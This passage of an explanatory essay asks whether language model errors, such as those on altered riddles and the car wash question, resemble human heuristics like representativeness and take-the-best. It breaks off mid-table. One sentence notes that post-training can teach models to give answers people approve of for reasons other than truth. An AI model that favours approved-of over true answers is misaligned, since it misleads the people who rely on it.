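# Language model errors and human heuristics: how far the comparison holds

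## The argument and how a language model produces an answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Many of their mistakes follow a pattern, with the same model repeatedly getting certain kinds of question wrong. Psychologists have studied patterned mistakes in people since the 1970s, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to catalogue cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. A common explanation is that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes lead to errors. Whether the models' mistakes are the same sort of thing is in dispute.

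In an old riddle, a cowboy comes to town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. Changing one word, so that he leaves on Monday, removes the trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) altered thirty riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. In nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model gave a clever reinterpretation where a literal answer would do. Memorization seems to be part of the cause. The more fully a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the better it did on that riddle and the worse it did on the altered version.

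Whether the riddle error is "human-style" depends on which people the models are compared with. A hundred adults who tried the same items showed the opposite pattern to the models, with 50.5% right on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. But the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant already knew the riddle, so these participants had no stock answer to fall back on. People who do have one can make much the same mistake as the models. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although the Ark was Noah's. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that early or smaller language models often said two as well. To decide which comparison matters, we need to know something about how the model arrives at an answer.

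### From question to answer

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. This step alone causes some errors. Models have had well-known trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", which may reach them as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as the separate letters a person sees. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this failure to a limit of perception. It shows that an error can be regular without involving shortcuts in reasoning.

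Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the phrase "So long and thanks for". In their example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then picks a token at random in proportion to these numbers, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With "all" in place, "the" has a probability of 0.77. The chance that the continuation begins "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and the probability of a whole answer is a longer product of the same kind:

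P(w₁ … wₙ | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | question, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Nothing in this loop checks the answer against anything outside the text. The description "it only predicts the next word" is true of the output, but we can infer very little from it about how the network arrives at its probabilities. The network might retrieve something close to a stored answer or carry out something close to a calculation, and in both cases it would output a list of probabilities over tokens.

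The probabilities come from training. In the first phase, pretraining, developers start with a network whose parameters (its adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them) are random. They run enormous amounts of text through it, much of it from the internet. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The trained model can answer questions because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, answers are likely continuations of questions. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the likely next word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". That exact question need not have appeared in the training text, because the text contains many others about authors. The same regularity could also cause errors. If nearly every text that opens with a cowboy and a Friday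 ends with a horse, the horse will be a likely continuation even when the question has changed.

In post-training, developers train the model further on hundreds of thousands of instructions and questions paired with good answers, and then train it to give the answers that people prefer. This makes the model useful, but it also adds another source of error, because people can approve of an answer for reasons other than its truth.

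Reasoning models go through a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more probable. OpenAI trains its reasoning models this way, according to its system card for GPT-5.6. After this training, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so these steps can reduce the probability of the answer that the question's wording first made likely. This matters for the riddles because Fascendini and colleagues collected all their responses without extended reasoning. When a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash spread on social media, an expert quoted by IBM said the models that failed were typically smaller or had "thinking" switched off.

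Because the program draws tokens by chance, a model can give different answers to the same question, and some wrong answers are just bad draws. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, it will be wrong about once in ten tries, and asking again will usually fix the mistake. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9, asking again will usually repeat the mistake. An error is systematic if it recurs under conditions one can identify, and only systematic errors are candidates for comparison with heuristics. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* claims that model errors come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around particular topics. The riddle errors do cluster, but by the form of the question rather than its topic, which may be why such errors look random to someone using a chatbot.

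The same test applies to human errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 70 people everyday reasoning questions and later repeated the ones they had got wrong. A wrong answer the first time nearly quadrupled the odds of a wrong answer the second time, which is hard to explain by guessing or inattention.

### The argument in five premises

The case for treating the models' systematic errors as human-style goes like this:

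1. Language models answer many questions by template matching. They respond to a question's resemblance to frequent past questions, even where a detail makes the usual answer wrong.
2. Human heuristics are also cheap procedures keyed to familiar cues.
3. Models and people fail in the same conditions.
4. The likeness reaches the cause of the errors, or the process that produces them, and not only the output.
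5. Hallucinations, the fluent false statements that models present as fact, belong to the same family.

*Conclusion:* it is right to understand these errors as human-style heuristics.

The opening premise covers only "many questions", so a model that works some problems out properly is not a counterexample. The argument depends more on the premise about human heuristics than it may appear to. Psychologists disagree about what a heuristic is and whether relying on one is a defect at all, and "cheap procedures keyed to familiar cues" is loose enough to cover a spam filter. A looser description is easier for models to satisfy, so we learn less when they do.

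Experiments can test premise 3, but their results are mixed. The altered riddles count against it, with the reservation about people who did not know the originals. Studdiford and Lupyan report evidence for it from 46 models and 142 people. In one of their questions, some coffee is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader is asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder because it is not on the stove, and 79% of people said so. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said it would get colder. The substitution does not change the logic, but it shifted the answers of a small Google model, Gemma 4 12B, in a moderately similar way (a correlation of 0.40 with human accuracy across items of this kind).

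The stronger models matched people less closely. On the main set of questions, people averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 87% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 90%, and both models avoided mistakes that people often made. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, another 2026 paper, likewise found that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias errors that earlier studies recorded on classic tests. Whether models fail where people fail therefore depends on which models are meant.

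Premise 5 widens the argument. Supporters of the wider claim point to false memories in people or, as Scott Alexander does in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, to students who guess in exams. Even if premise 5 is false, the argument about riddles and stews is unaffected. That argument does need premise 4, because without it the conclusion is only that two very different systems sometimes get the same things wrong.

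### Likeness of output, cause and process

"Human-style" can mean at least three things. Likeness of output means that models and people give the same wrong answers to the same questions. Likeness of cause means that their errors arise for the same reasons, such as limited resources or adaptation to a similar environment. Likeness of process means that the steps leading to the error are alike in the model and the mind.

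Two pocket calculators show why the distinction matters. When you enter 27 + 35, both display 52 instead of 62. One has a faulty circuit that loses the carried 1. The other adds correctly, but the lower left bar of its tens digit is dead, which makes a 6 look like a 5. From this sum alone, they seem to have the same fault. But when you enter 41 + 21, which needs no carrying, the calculator with the faulty circuit correctly displays 62, while the one with the dead bar displays 52.

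The cause of an error is also distinct from the steps that produce it. If one spilled cup of tea broke both calculators, their errors would have the same cause but come about by different steps. A child who has not learned to carry will also write 52, by the same steps as the faulty circuit but for a different reason.

Similar output is still some evidence of a similar process. Two calculators that give the same thousand unusual wrong answers probably have the same fault, and an item-by-item match between models and people deserves more weight than a shared failure on one famous puzzle. But this inference assumes that neither calculator got its answers from the other, and language models learn from text that people wrote.

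Correct answers alone are also a poor guide to process. Fascendini and colleagues cite Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, who pointed out that a correct output proves that a system can produce the answer but reveals little about how. To study process, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off selected components inside models. The match with human answers fell most when they switched off components that respond to the particular content of a question, such as whether it mentions a painting or a mountain. This is direct evidence about the models, but the researchers could not do the same to their human participants, so the human half of the comparison still rests on behaviour.

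### The main positions

Some researchers argue that the errors are heuristics in the human sense. Studdiford and Lupyan hold that neural networks, including brains, solve problems by matching patterns, and that this suits the messy questions of everyday life better than abstract rules would. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) stress how much this ability can do. For example, a model recovered "He dragged a spare chair" from the nonsense sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk".

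A rival explanation is that models copy human biases from the human writing they train on, without needing a shortcut of their own. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) proposes that even scientific studies that plainly label a behaviour as biased may strengthen that bias in models trained on them.

Other researchers trace the errors to the training task and regard them as unlike human errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, found that GPT-4, now an old model, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable and 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding rule was the same. They conclude that researchers should treat models as a distinct type of system. Yet their method comes from the study of minds. They ask what problem a system developed to solve, in what environment and with what computational limits. Someone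 could accept their whole account and still think that human and model errors have similar causes at that very general level, with different pressures shaping each system.

The last position is that words for human thinking should not be applied to language models. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that a model has no access to the world its words refer to, so "judgement" misdescribes what it does. Quattrociocchi's group had people and models rate the credibility of news sources. Even where the ratings agreed, the models' justifications drew on patterns in language, while people appealed to facts and experience. However, a model's justification is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the rating. Grzankowski and colleagues keep the term "cognitive bias" for convenience and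 are willing to define it without reference to a mind, as an unexpected but systematic departure from the best possible performance on a task.

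## What psychologists mean by a heuristic

Most psychologists could accept premise 2, which describes heuristics as procedures that take little effort and rely on familiar cues. But some study heuristics mainly as a source of error, while others think they are often the best way to decide when time and knowledge are short. So before we call a language model's mistake "heuristic", we need to know whose account we are using and how much it requires.

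### Good enough instead of best

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a decision-maker knows all the options, can attach a value and a probability to every outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people perform, or could perform, these calculations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power that people and other organisms have.

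One of the paper's examples is a person selling a house. Offers come in one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. An ideal seller would refuse any offer below the price they could expect to get by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives each day, it is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. On the third day the seller takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day they should accept only an offer above $15,000. Half the time the second day's offer will be above that, averaging $17,500, and otherwise the seller waits and gets $15,000 on average. A seller who refuses the first offer can therefore expect $16,250, so that is the least they should accept on the first day. Even with only three days, the seller has to know the odds of every offer on every remaining day.

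Simon's more realistic seller sets a high minimum price, watches the offers, adjusts the minimum up or down, and takes the first offer that meets it. Psychologists call this minimum an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. On this account, a seller who takes $16,000 on Monday has not reasoned badly, even if waiting until Tuesday would have brought $18,000.

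A heuristic can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next eight moves by each player. When Simon looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions.

Simon later called this strategy satisficing, a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing", and the wider view became known as bounded rationality. He also compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the mind's computing power as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complain that psychologists mostly focused on human limits and neglected the environment.

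### Inferring the shortcut from the error

The best-known research on human limits began by asking what people do if they do not calculate probabilities. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) answered this by looking at people's mistakes, and explained the method by analogy with eyesight. We judge how far away an object is partly by how sharp it looks, which works because distant objects in a scene do look blurrier than near ones. But people tend to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on clear days. These errors suggest that people rely on sharpness, since someone who judged distance in some other way would have no reason to go wrong in haze.

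Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman inferred three heuristics from the errors people make when judging probability and quantity. People who rely on availability judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. More English words have *r* as their third letter than begin with it, but most people think the opposite because it is easier to search memory by first letter. Anchoring means starting from some number and adjusting it too little. Representativeness means judging how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles the category.

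In one experiment on representativeness, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The odds that a given sketch describes an engineer should be more than five times higher in the first case, but the two groups of participants gave essentially the same answers. When they had no sketch, participants used the proportions correctly. But when a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, they put the chance of an engineer at 50%, whatever the proportions.

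The most famous case came later. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The feminist bank teller won with 85% of the answers. This cannot be right, because

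P(bank teller) = P(bank teller and feminist) + P(bank teller and not feminist)

and the last term cannot be negative. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembles a typical member of each class, without being asked about probability. Most, 85%, put the feminist bank teller between the feminist and the bank teller. Across all the statements, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance had a correlation of 0.98. The students asked about probability seem to have answered a question about resemblance instead. This explanation is not circular, because the study measured resemblance separately instead of inferring it from the error alone. Kahneman later made famous a division between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, in which such answers belong to the fast kind.

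Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 definition of a judgmental heuristic fits this case closely. They define it as a strategy, deliberate or not, that relies on a "natural assessment", something people work out anyway as they perceive and understand, such as how similar two things are.

One objection is that the students read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", since otherwise there seems little point in offering both options. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, discusses the reply that this reading should still put the plain bank teller first, because most bank tellers, even former protesters, are probably not active feminists. That reply depends on a guess. Better evidence is that the feminist bank teller still ranked as more probable in versions where no student saw both statements. The wording does matter, though. When students rated each statement on a scale, 82%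 rated the feminist bank teller higher, but only 57% did when the plain statement made explicit that Linda might or might not be a feminist as well.

Doctors did no better in their own field. When asked about a patient with a blood clot in the lung, they tended to rank the combination of partial paralysis and shortness of breath as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, they made this error 91% of the time on average. Of the 62 doctors who were asked how they had understood the question, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one. So misreading explains only part of the effect.

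### One good reason

Gigerenzer and Goldstein wanted to know whether a simple rule could do well in the real world. Their example is deciding which of two German cities has more people, using only what one can remember. The rule they tested, take-the-best, goes like this:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, continue.
2. Recall the most reliable clue to city size that you have not yet tried.
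3. Check whether one city has the feature and the other does not, as far as you know.
4. If so, stop searching. If not, return to step 2 and try the next clue.
5. Choose the city with the feature. If no clue separates the two, guess.

The reliability of a clue, or its validity, is the proportion of pairs it gets right when one city has the feature and the other lacks it:

validity = P(A is larger than B | A has the feature and B does not)

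For example, if one city has a football team in the top league and the other does not, the city with the team is larger 87% of the time. Here are the six most valid clues for two pairs of cities, from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data:

| Clue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne | Stuttgart | Dortmund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
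| Top-league football team | 0.87 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes | yes | no |

Suppose you recognise Hamburg and Cologne and know all these facts. The first four clues do not distinguish between them. The fifth does, because Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not, so you stop and choose Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg has about 1.65 million people and Cologne has about 0.95 million. You never consider the licence plate, which would have pointed to Cologne. The same steps lead you to choose Stuttgart over Dortmund, but Dortmund is larger by about 19,000 people.

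Checking more clues instead of stopping early would not have prevented that mistake. The full data have nine clues, and if you count the clues in each city's favour, Stuttgart still beats Dortmund by six to five. Hamburg and Cologne tie at five each, so a person who counted every clue would have to guess at a question that take-the-best gets right.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein then ran a competition over all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest German cities, using simulated people who knew different amounts. Take-the-best averaged 65.8% correct. Multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, averaged 65.7%, even though it used the actual populations to set its weights. Take-the-best needed about six of a possible twenty pieces of information per question.

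Knowing less can even help people judge which of two cities is larger. In a small survey of Chicago students, the German cities they recognised were larger than the ones they did not in about 80% of comparisons. Someone who recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else will recognise exactly one city in about half of the pairs. Choosing that city is right 80% of the time, and guessing on the other pairs is right half the time, for a total of 65%. Someone who recognises every city but knows nothing else can only guess, and scores 50%.

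The competition is limited evidence because it took place in a single environment and its clues came already sorted by validity, an order that a real person would have to learn. The sorting mattered less than one might expect, since a version that tried clues in random order still averaged 64.7%. A larger limitation is that the simulation did not test whether people use take-the-best. For the competition, the paper assumes that they do, and it cites other studies as evidence.

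Take-the-last, the variant closest to template matching, starts with the clue that settled the previous question. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compare it with the Einstellung effect, in which people first try the method that solved their most recent problem. In an early trial, they paired the largest city with all the others, then the next largest, and so on. Take-the-last beat every competitor by about ten percentage points, because a clue that had just pointed to a large city was likely to point to it again. When they shuffled the pairs, it came in slightly behind take-the-best, at 64.5%.

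Ecological rationality is the view that we should judge a heuristic by how well it suits the environment in which people use it. For example, being a state capital is a decent clue to a city's size in Germany, but in the United States it would wrongly suggest that Albany is larger than New York.

### Are these rules errors at all?

Tversky and Kahneman, who in 1974 described their heuristics as "highly economical and usually effective", agree with their critics that shortcuts are useful. The dispute is partly over what counts as a mistake. Gigerenzer and Goldstein object that Kahneman and Tversky's research, known as the heuristics-and-biases programme, treats any departure from the laws of probability as an error. They would rather judge a procedure by whether it is quick, psychologically plausible and accurate about the real world. Gigerenzer (2008) goes further and rejects the ideas that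 heuristics are always second-best and that people use them only because their minds are limited.

Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish coherence from correspondence in *The roots of rationality*. Judgements are coherent when they are consistent with one another and with probability theory, and they have correspondence when they match the facts. The answer about Stuttgart fails on correspondence, because Dortmund has more people. The students' answers about Linda fail only on coherence, because she is fictional and nobody can be wrong about her job. One can reasonably ask what harm this incoherence does.

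Relying on a heuristic can cost people money. Tversky and Kahneman offered people a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each person chose a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, so it is always at least as good a bet. But the longer one looks more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the people playing for real money chose it. A misunderstanding of the word "probable" is unlikely to explain this, because the bet did not use the word.

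Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that a small change of wording can remove most of the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure cannot be higher, but 65% of the students made it higher. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, only 25% did. If people's grasp of the rule depends this much on the wording, a score on one version of a puzzle is weak evidence of how they reason in general. Bhui and colleagues also point out that errors tend to be larger when people read about a one-off scenario than when they can practise and see the results.

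Gigerenzer's other complaint, made in a 1996 reply to Kahneman and Tversky, was that their heuristics are vague. "Representativeness" does not specify which features count towards resemblance or how much. Take-the-best specifies where the search starts, when it stops and which city a person will choose, so its predictions can be wrong about particular people on particular questions. Goldstein and Gigerenzer require models of heuristics to be precise enough to run on a computer and to account for both good and poor reasoning, so the same rule should explain both Hamburg and Stuttgart. This seems a fair demand to make of explanations of language models too, since it is easy to call an error a "shortcut" without specifying the shortcut.

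### Paying for thought

If thinking has a cost, we can put the cost into the definition of a good decision. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea as resource-rational analysis. Of all the procedures *h* that a mind could run, the best one is

h* = the h that maximises [expected payoff of h − expected cost of computing h]

In the city competition, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time and needed 5.91 pieces of information on average. Take-the-last was right 64.5% of the time and needed 5.29. As a rough calculation, suppose a correct answer scores 1 point and each piece of information recalled subtracts *c* points. Take-the-best then scores 0.658 − 5.91*c* on average, and take-the-last scores 0.645 − 5.29*c*. Take-the-best is better when *c* is below about 0.02, and take-the-last is better above that. Once *c* reaches about 0.03, tossing a coin is better than either, because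 it scores 0.5 on average without any recall.

This differs from satisficing. Simon's central argument was that people generally do not know how much time and effort further searching would take, so they cannot weigh that against the benefit. A person who tried to work out the best procedure would also have to spend time and effort on that calculation, then on deciding how long to calculate, and so on without end. Bhui and colleagues conclude that this kind of optimality can only be approximate, and that some part of the decision system must be fixed in advance, perhaps by slower processes such as development or evolution.

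They also mention a worry that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain any behaviour as optimal. In the example above, we could set c at 0.025 if somebody uses take-the-last, or at 0.05 if they guess, and call either choice optimal. The analysis is informative only when we measure the cost separately, or when we change it and correctly predict what people will do.

### Evolution and lopsided mistakes

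The forum post *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* contrasts the view that biases make good use of limited computing power with another common view, that they are adaptations to the Pleistocene that no longer work. Evolutionary psychologists have explained biases both as adaptations that still make sense and as outdated ones.

Error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, starts from the fact that some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose you hear a rustle in the grass, and the probability that it is a snake is *p*. If you jump back and there is no snake, you pay the cost of a false alarm. If you stay where you are and there is a snake, you pay the cost of a miss. On average, jumping costs (1 − p) × false alarm, and staying costs p × miss. You should jump when

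(1 − p) × false alarm < p × miss

which rearranges to

p > false alarm / (false alarm + miss)

Suppose that missing a snake is 20 times as bad as jumping at a harmless rustle. It is then better to jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If five out of a hundred rustles are snakes, jumping every time produces 95 false alarms, while never jumping produces five misses, which are as bad as 100 false alarms. So it is better to jump every time, even though you will be wrong 95 times out of 100 and an observer who counted only your mistakes would call you badly biased.

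Haselton and Buss argued that natural selection should favour such lopsided errors wherever one mistake was more harmful to our ancestors than the opposite mistake. Their best-known application is men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest, on the reasoning that a missed opportunity reduced a man's chances of having children more than a rejection did. But this reasoning is about when to act, and the bias is in what men believe. You can correctly think there is a 5% chance of a snake and jump anyway. The theory is therefore incomplete without a further reason why evolution would distort the belief instead of making people readier to act on it.

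Evolutionary mismatch occurs when the environment changes faster than the adaptation. A taste for sugar and fat was useful when both were scarce, but causes trouble now that supermarkets make them plentiful. In the snake example, if a good antivenom reduces the loss caused by a miss from 20 to 1, the right threshold becomes 50%. Someone who still follows the previously correct rule of jumping at every rustle loses 95 to avoid losing 5.

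Such stories are easy to make up afterwards. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a 2026 review of a book by the psychologist Gary Marcus, repeats an example that Marcus finds dubious: that natural selection favoured schizophrenia because visions were useful to tribal shamans. Marcus prefers to see the mind's flaws as kluges, clumsy workarounds left over from earlier stages of evolution. The reviewer objects that this is also too easy, because Marcus tends to go straight from an error to a kluge. The same flaw could be an adaptation, a mismatch, or a side effect of doing something else well. For example, the review describes a 1993 experiment by Jeffrey Elman, in which a neural network with a large memory failed to learn basic grammar. It succeeded when Elman restricted its memory at first and expanded it later, so what looks like a defect helped it learn.

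Error management theory can be abused in the same way as resource-rational analysis, because nobody can measure how much a missed snake or a missed mating opportunity harmed our ancestors. A researcher who sees people raise many false alarms can always assume that misses were more harmful. A better test is to set the harm of each error first, then look for a case where false alarms are worse than misses. If a false alarm is 20 times as harmful as a miss, people should be slow to act, waiting until they are about 95% sure. Leda Cosmides's evolutionary claim that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats also makes testable predictions, about which versions of a logic puzzle people will find easy.

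### What makes an error heuristic

A mistake is not heuristic just because it recurs. The calculator that always loses the carried 1 makes a perfectly regular mistake, but the fault saves no effort, and nobody kept it because it gave good answers. Goldstein and Gigerenzer also want a heuristic to rest on evolved psychological capacities, such as memory and perception. Taken literally, this would exclude language models by definition, whatever their errors turned out to be like. Without that condition, the traditions give us this checklist:

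- *A resource limit.* The system is short of time, information or computing power, and the procedure saves some of it. This comes from Simon and from resource-rational analysis. If it holds, giving the system more of what it lacks should usually reduce the error.
- *A fit to an environment.* The procedure works well on the problems that the system usually meets, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein require. We have to be able to describe that environment without using the errors to define it.
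- *A selection process.* Something in the system's history, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, favoured the procedure because of its results. Evolutionary explanations need this most, and it is often the hardest part to establish.
- *A characteristic error.* The procedure predicts which questions will go wrong and what the wrong answer will be. Tversky and Kahneman's work on Linda sets the standard here, because they measured resemblance separately from the error that it was meant to explain.

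## Do language models answer by matching familiar templates?

Premise 1 is that language models answer many questions by matching templates. Critics often make the broader claim that the models are "just" pattern matchers. That claim is hard to dispute, mainly because it is unclear what it rules out.

### Pattern matching in general

Anything that learns from examples matches patterns in some sense, including a doctor who recognises measles from a rash and a mathematician who sees that an old technique will solve a new problem. If a model gets an altered riddle wrong, we can say it matched the wrong pattern, and if it gets the riddle right, that it matched a subtler one. Used this broadly, "pattern matching" is compatible with every possible result, so critics are right that it explains nothing.

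Template matching is the narrower idea that a model gives the usual answer even when a detail makes it wrong. We can test whether a model does this by changing the detail and seeing whether its answer changes too.

Template matching differs from both memorisation and learning a general rule. Suppose a model has trained on the problem "Tom has 5 apples and eats 2. How many apples are left?" If it has only memorised the answer, it will give 3 here but fail when Tom has 7 apples and eats 3. If it has learned a template that calls for subtraction whenever a problem gives an amount of food and a smaller number, it will get the new problem right. But it will also answer 4 when Tom has 7 apples and eats 3 pears. A model that has learned how eating affects the number of apples will answer 7. The difference between a template and a rule is partly a matter of degree, since a template with enough exceptions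 would also get the pear problem right.

Neural networks trained on examples can learn general rules, not just templates. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, but with 113 numbers instead of 12. For a long time it got the sums it had trained on right and the others wrong, but then it became accurate on nearly all of them. The researchers examined the network's inner workings and found that it treated numbers as rotations around a circle and combined the rotations. However, this network was tiny and had only one task to learn.

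### Small changes to old problems

In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. Around 2024, people began giving chatbots a version with only a man, a goat and a boat big enough for both. The chatbots' answers often had the man cross the river several times when one crossing was enough.

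*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 benchmark by researchers at Apple, made similar changes to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis for three days, and five of them are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total, although their size doesn't affect how many kiwis he has.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested models on a short problem, changing only the numbers. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of sisters Alice has, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, because the models did well with all the numbers when asked how many girls there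 were in total, which requires the same addition.

This is good evidence that the models had not learned the general rule, which works for any numbers. But it does not fit template matching very well either, because a model that repeated the number of sisters in the question would have been wrong with every pair.

A model can also start passing a puzzle because the puzzle has become popular. In the study, a small Llama model went from zero to strong scores after the researchers trained it on examples of the problem, and they report signs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already seen the older published versions. All the models in these three examples are now old, including the reasoning models that Nezhurina and colleagues tested. Those models, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better, but their results still fluctuated.

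### The car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question fits the definition of template matching well. People often ask whether to walk or drive somewhere, and the usual answer for a place 50 metres away is to walk. Here, the purpose of the trip makes that answer wrong.

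The AI company Opper then gave the question to 53 models. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 got it right on a single try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time and the other 15 varied. The error is systematic for at least those 33.

The models also had to give reasons. Those that answered wrongly gave similar ones, saying that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose walking. Two models from Perplexity said "drive" on the first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. On the ten later tries, one of the two made the same argument but concluded each time that the user should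 walk, so its right answer on the first try was no sign that it had taken the car into account.

Opper also arranged for 10,000 people to answer the question, and 71.5% said to drive. Only seven of the 53 models did better than the people. More than a quarter of the people made the same mistake as the models, a larger share than many commentators assumed. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, asserts that every human immediately sees the answer to a similar question about returning a rental car across the street, but the study has no formal human baseline.

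The human figure is some evidence that people and models produce similar answers, though it is hard to know how much. Each person saw the question once and chose between two buttons. Some of the 28.5% may have relied on the short distance, and others may have clicked without thinking about the question. Asking them again, or putting the car wash farther away in the question, would have helped to separate these groups.

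### Moving the car wash

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did move the car wash, though only for models. They used seven models with public weights, which allowed them to read off the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the answer. Their score at a distance *d* is

score(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A score of 0 means that "walk" and "drive" are equally probable, +2.2 means that "walk" is about nine times as probable, and negative scores favour "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured "walk" on every phrasing of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. Across this question and two similar ones, about filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre, those six models favoured the right answer for only 9 of 108 prompts.

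The researchers then tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. A model that ignored the purpose of the trip would have the same scores for both trips. A model that decided only by the need for a car would have the same score for the car wash at every distance, and that score would be below zero.

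The models did something in between. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as their scores for coffee, but were lower by a roughly constant amount:

car wash score(d) ≈ coffee shop score(d) + shift

The average shift ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. Here are three of them:

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average shift | First tested distance at which it favours driving to the car wash |
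|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

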